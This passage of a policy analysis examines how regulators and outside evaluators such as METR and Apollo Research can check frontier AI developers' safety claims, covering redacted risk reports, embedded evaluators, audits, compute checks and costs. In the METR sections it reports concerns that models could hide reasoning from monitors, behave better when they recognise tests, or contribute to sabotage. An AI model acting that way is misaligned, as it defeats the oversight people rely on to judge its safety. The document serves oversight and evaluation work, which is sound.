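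A model might also behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it to. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. A regulator can therefore be more certain about who has access to a file than about how a model will behave in the future.

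Developers also make choices that no test can verify. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that they decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would help officials notice, for example, that two companies with the same test score had set different pass marks, but it wouldn't show whether either score was accurate.

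#### The UK and US institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also test frontier models by agreement with the developers. Neither appears to have the legal power to demand access. Their tests can still find faults that a company has missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

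A voluntary arrangement suits this kind of work because both sides want to find the fault. It works less well for checking a claim the company would rather leave unexamined, because the company can decline the test or limit its scope. The institutes could lend their expertise to a regulator that has the power to compel access but too few specialists.

#### Proposals for EU evaluation teams

444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that Hungary wants the EU to have its own Frontier AI Safety Team, which could assess risks while developers are still building and testing a model, and could slow or stop work it considers dangerous. Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, said companies' voluntary promises were not enough. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that Hungary wants the evaluators to have security clearance, and that Finland and Estonia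 have called for an independent capacity to assess the most advanced models.

Giving a team the powers Hungary proposed would probably require new legislation, because the AI Act largely does not apply to testing before release. The Finnish and Estonian request is easier to meet, since Article 92 already lets the Commission evaluate models that are on the market.

### METR's reviews of redacted reports

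METR, a private reviewer, has tested one way to check a public document that omits information. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR also obtained non-public evidence from the company in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025).

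METR found the redactions "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. It also found that the public version accurately marked where they were, which matters because readers who can't see that a passage has been removed will think they have the whole argument and won't allow for what is missing.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disputed part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this claim did not specify which tasks it covered and did not apply to simple reasoning about bad goals or about whether the model was being tested. Anthropic might therefore have been overconfident about how reliably it could monitor the model.

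METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. This time it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

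METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator that must judge a model before release would not have this public evidence, so it should expect to be less certain than METR was.

Reviews like METR's of Anthropic are more likely to catch a bad inference than a false factual claim. METR could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic for much of the non-public evidence. If the company had miscounted something and repeated the error in every document, METR would have been unlikely to notice. METR examined how models behave, so its approval of the redactions does not show that Anthropic protects its weights well.

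In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no redacted information from the companies was important to its conclusions. This is more useful to readers than a judgement that the redactions were justified, because a company can have a good reason to redact information that would have changed readers' minds. Regulators could require the same statement from anyone who reviews a redacted document.

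### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, except to user data, legal material and model architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories but cannot stop it from publishing.

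OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives four organisations access tailored to particular projects. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

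This rule weakens the check most when an official answer is wrong, because an employee who knows that may not want a manager to hear about the conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but employees may still hesitate. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn blame their dismissal on how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

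One term of the pilot partly makes up for these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers will therefore be able to tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and did not find it, or was not permitted to look. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

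### Audit laws and the White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 commits the companies that signed it to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, but nobody can enforce it. The companies choose whom to hire and what to show the auditor or evaluator. A company could comply with the wording by paying one firm to review one policy.

State law may eventually be stricter. Illinois's SB 315 is due to introduce annual audits from 2028. California legislators considered requiring outside audits in SB 53 but removed the requirement before passing the law. California's AB 1405 would create a state registry of auditors.

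An annual audit would make it harder for a company to neglect a control for years, but its value depends on the standard the auditors use. If they only check whether the company follows its own framework, a company that promises little will pass easily. The auditors also need records from the whole year. A company that deletes its access logs after 90 days could not show in December who had copied the weights in March. A registry of auditors could make it easier to identify those with a poor record, but it would not increase the number of people who can do the work.

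### The request to verify developers' claims

A November 2026 open letter urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act in full and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. According to Uuk, the signatories argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

Both examples are among the easier claims to check. Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with less than 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The cloud company's invoice shows that the developer used 10,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and the software achieves 40 per cent of this, the total is:

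10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^25

If an invoice shows more chip use than a developer reported for a training run, the developer has to explain the difference, though it may have used the chips for something else as well. Another company issued the invoice, so the developer could not easily have altered it. Officials would find no comparable outside record of who reviewed a dataset for poisoning.

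#### Cost

A regulator that tried to check everything would need many staff. METR and Apollo Research each have six people on their current assignments. If the EU placed a team of that size at each of 15 companies, it would need 90 people, nearly three-quarters of the AI Office's current staff of around 125.

The EU could check a few claims at random. Suppose each developer makes 20 important claims a year and the AI Office verifies three of them. A lie would have a 15 per cent chance of being checked. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so the expected fine for a lie would be up to €45 million if the check always exposed it. Random checks would deter a calculating company, but they would not prevent honest mistakes. That is a reason to choose some claims by how much damage an error could do.

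#### Independence

Critics doubt that the current private evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

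His point about authority is the stronger one. METR's published disagreements suggest that its ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic, though outsiders cannot tell whether they softened the criticism. But METR cannot compel Anthropic to produce a log or change a practice. A regulator using METR's findings could do both, so private evaluation is more useful as evidence for a regulator than as a substitute for one.

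Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a different conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to meet that condition but still has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

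#### Scarce expertise

Few people can judge both a frontier model and the security around it, and developers compete to hire them. Money helps to some extent. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But a newly hired evaluator needs time to learn how a particular company trains and stores its models.

Developers are starting to use AI for some of this work. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was assessing its own maker's report. A human auditor could not search that much material so quickly. Such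 a review gives humans a useful list of passages to check, but a regulator should not accept it as independent evidence, especially when the report concerns whether Claude models can be trusted.

#### More people with access

Every outside reviewer is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case. An organisation that holds unredacted reports from several developers is likely to attract more determined attacks.

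The risk depends on what the reviewers can do with their access. If six auditors receive permission to copy the weights, the number of people who can do so rises from 40 to 46. The auditors don't need that permission to check the developer's list. They can read the permissions on the company's computers, watch an engineer compare the list with the logs, and use a dummy file in the test break-in.
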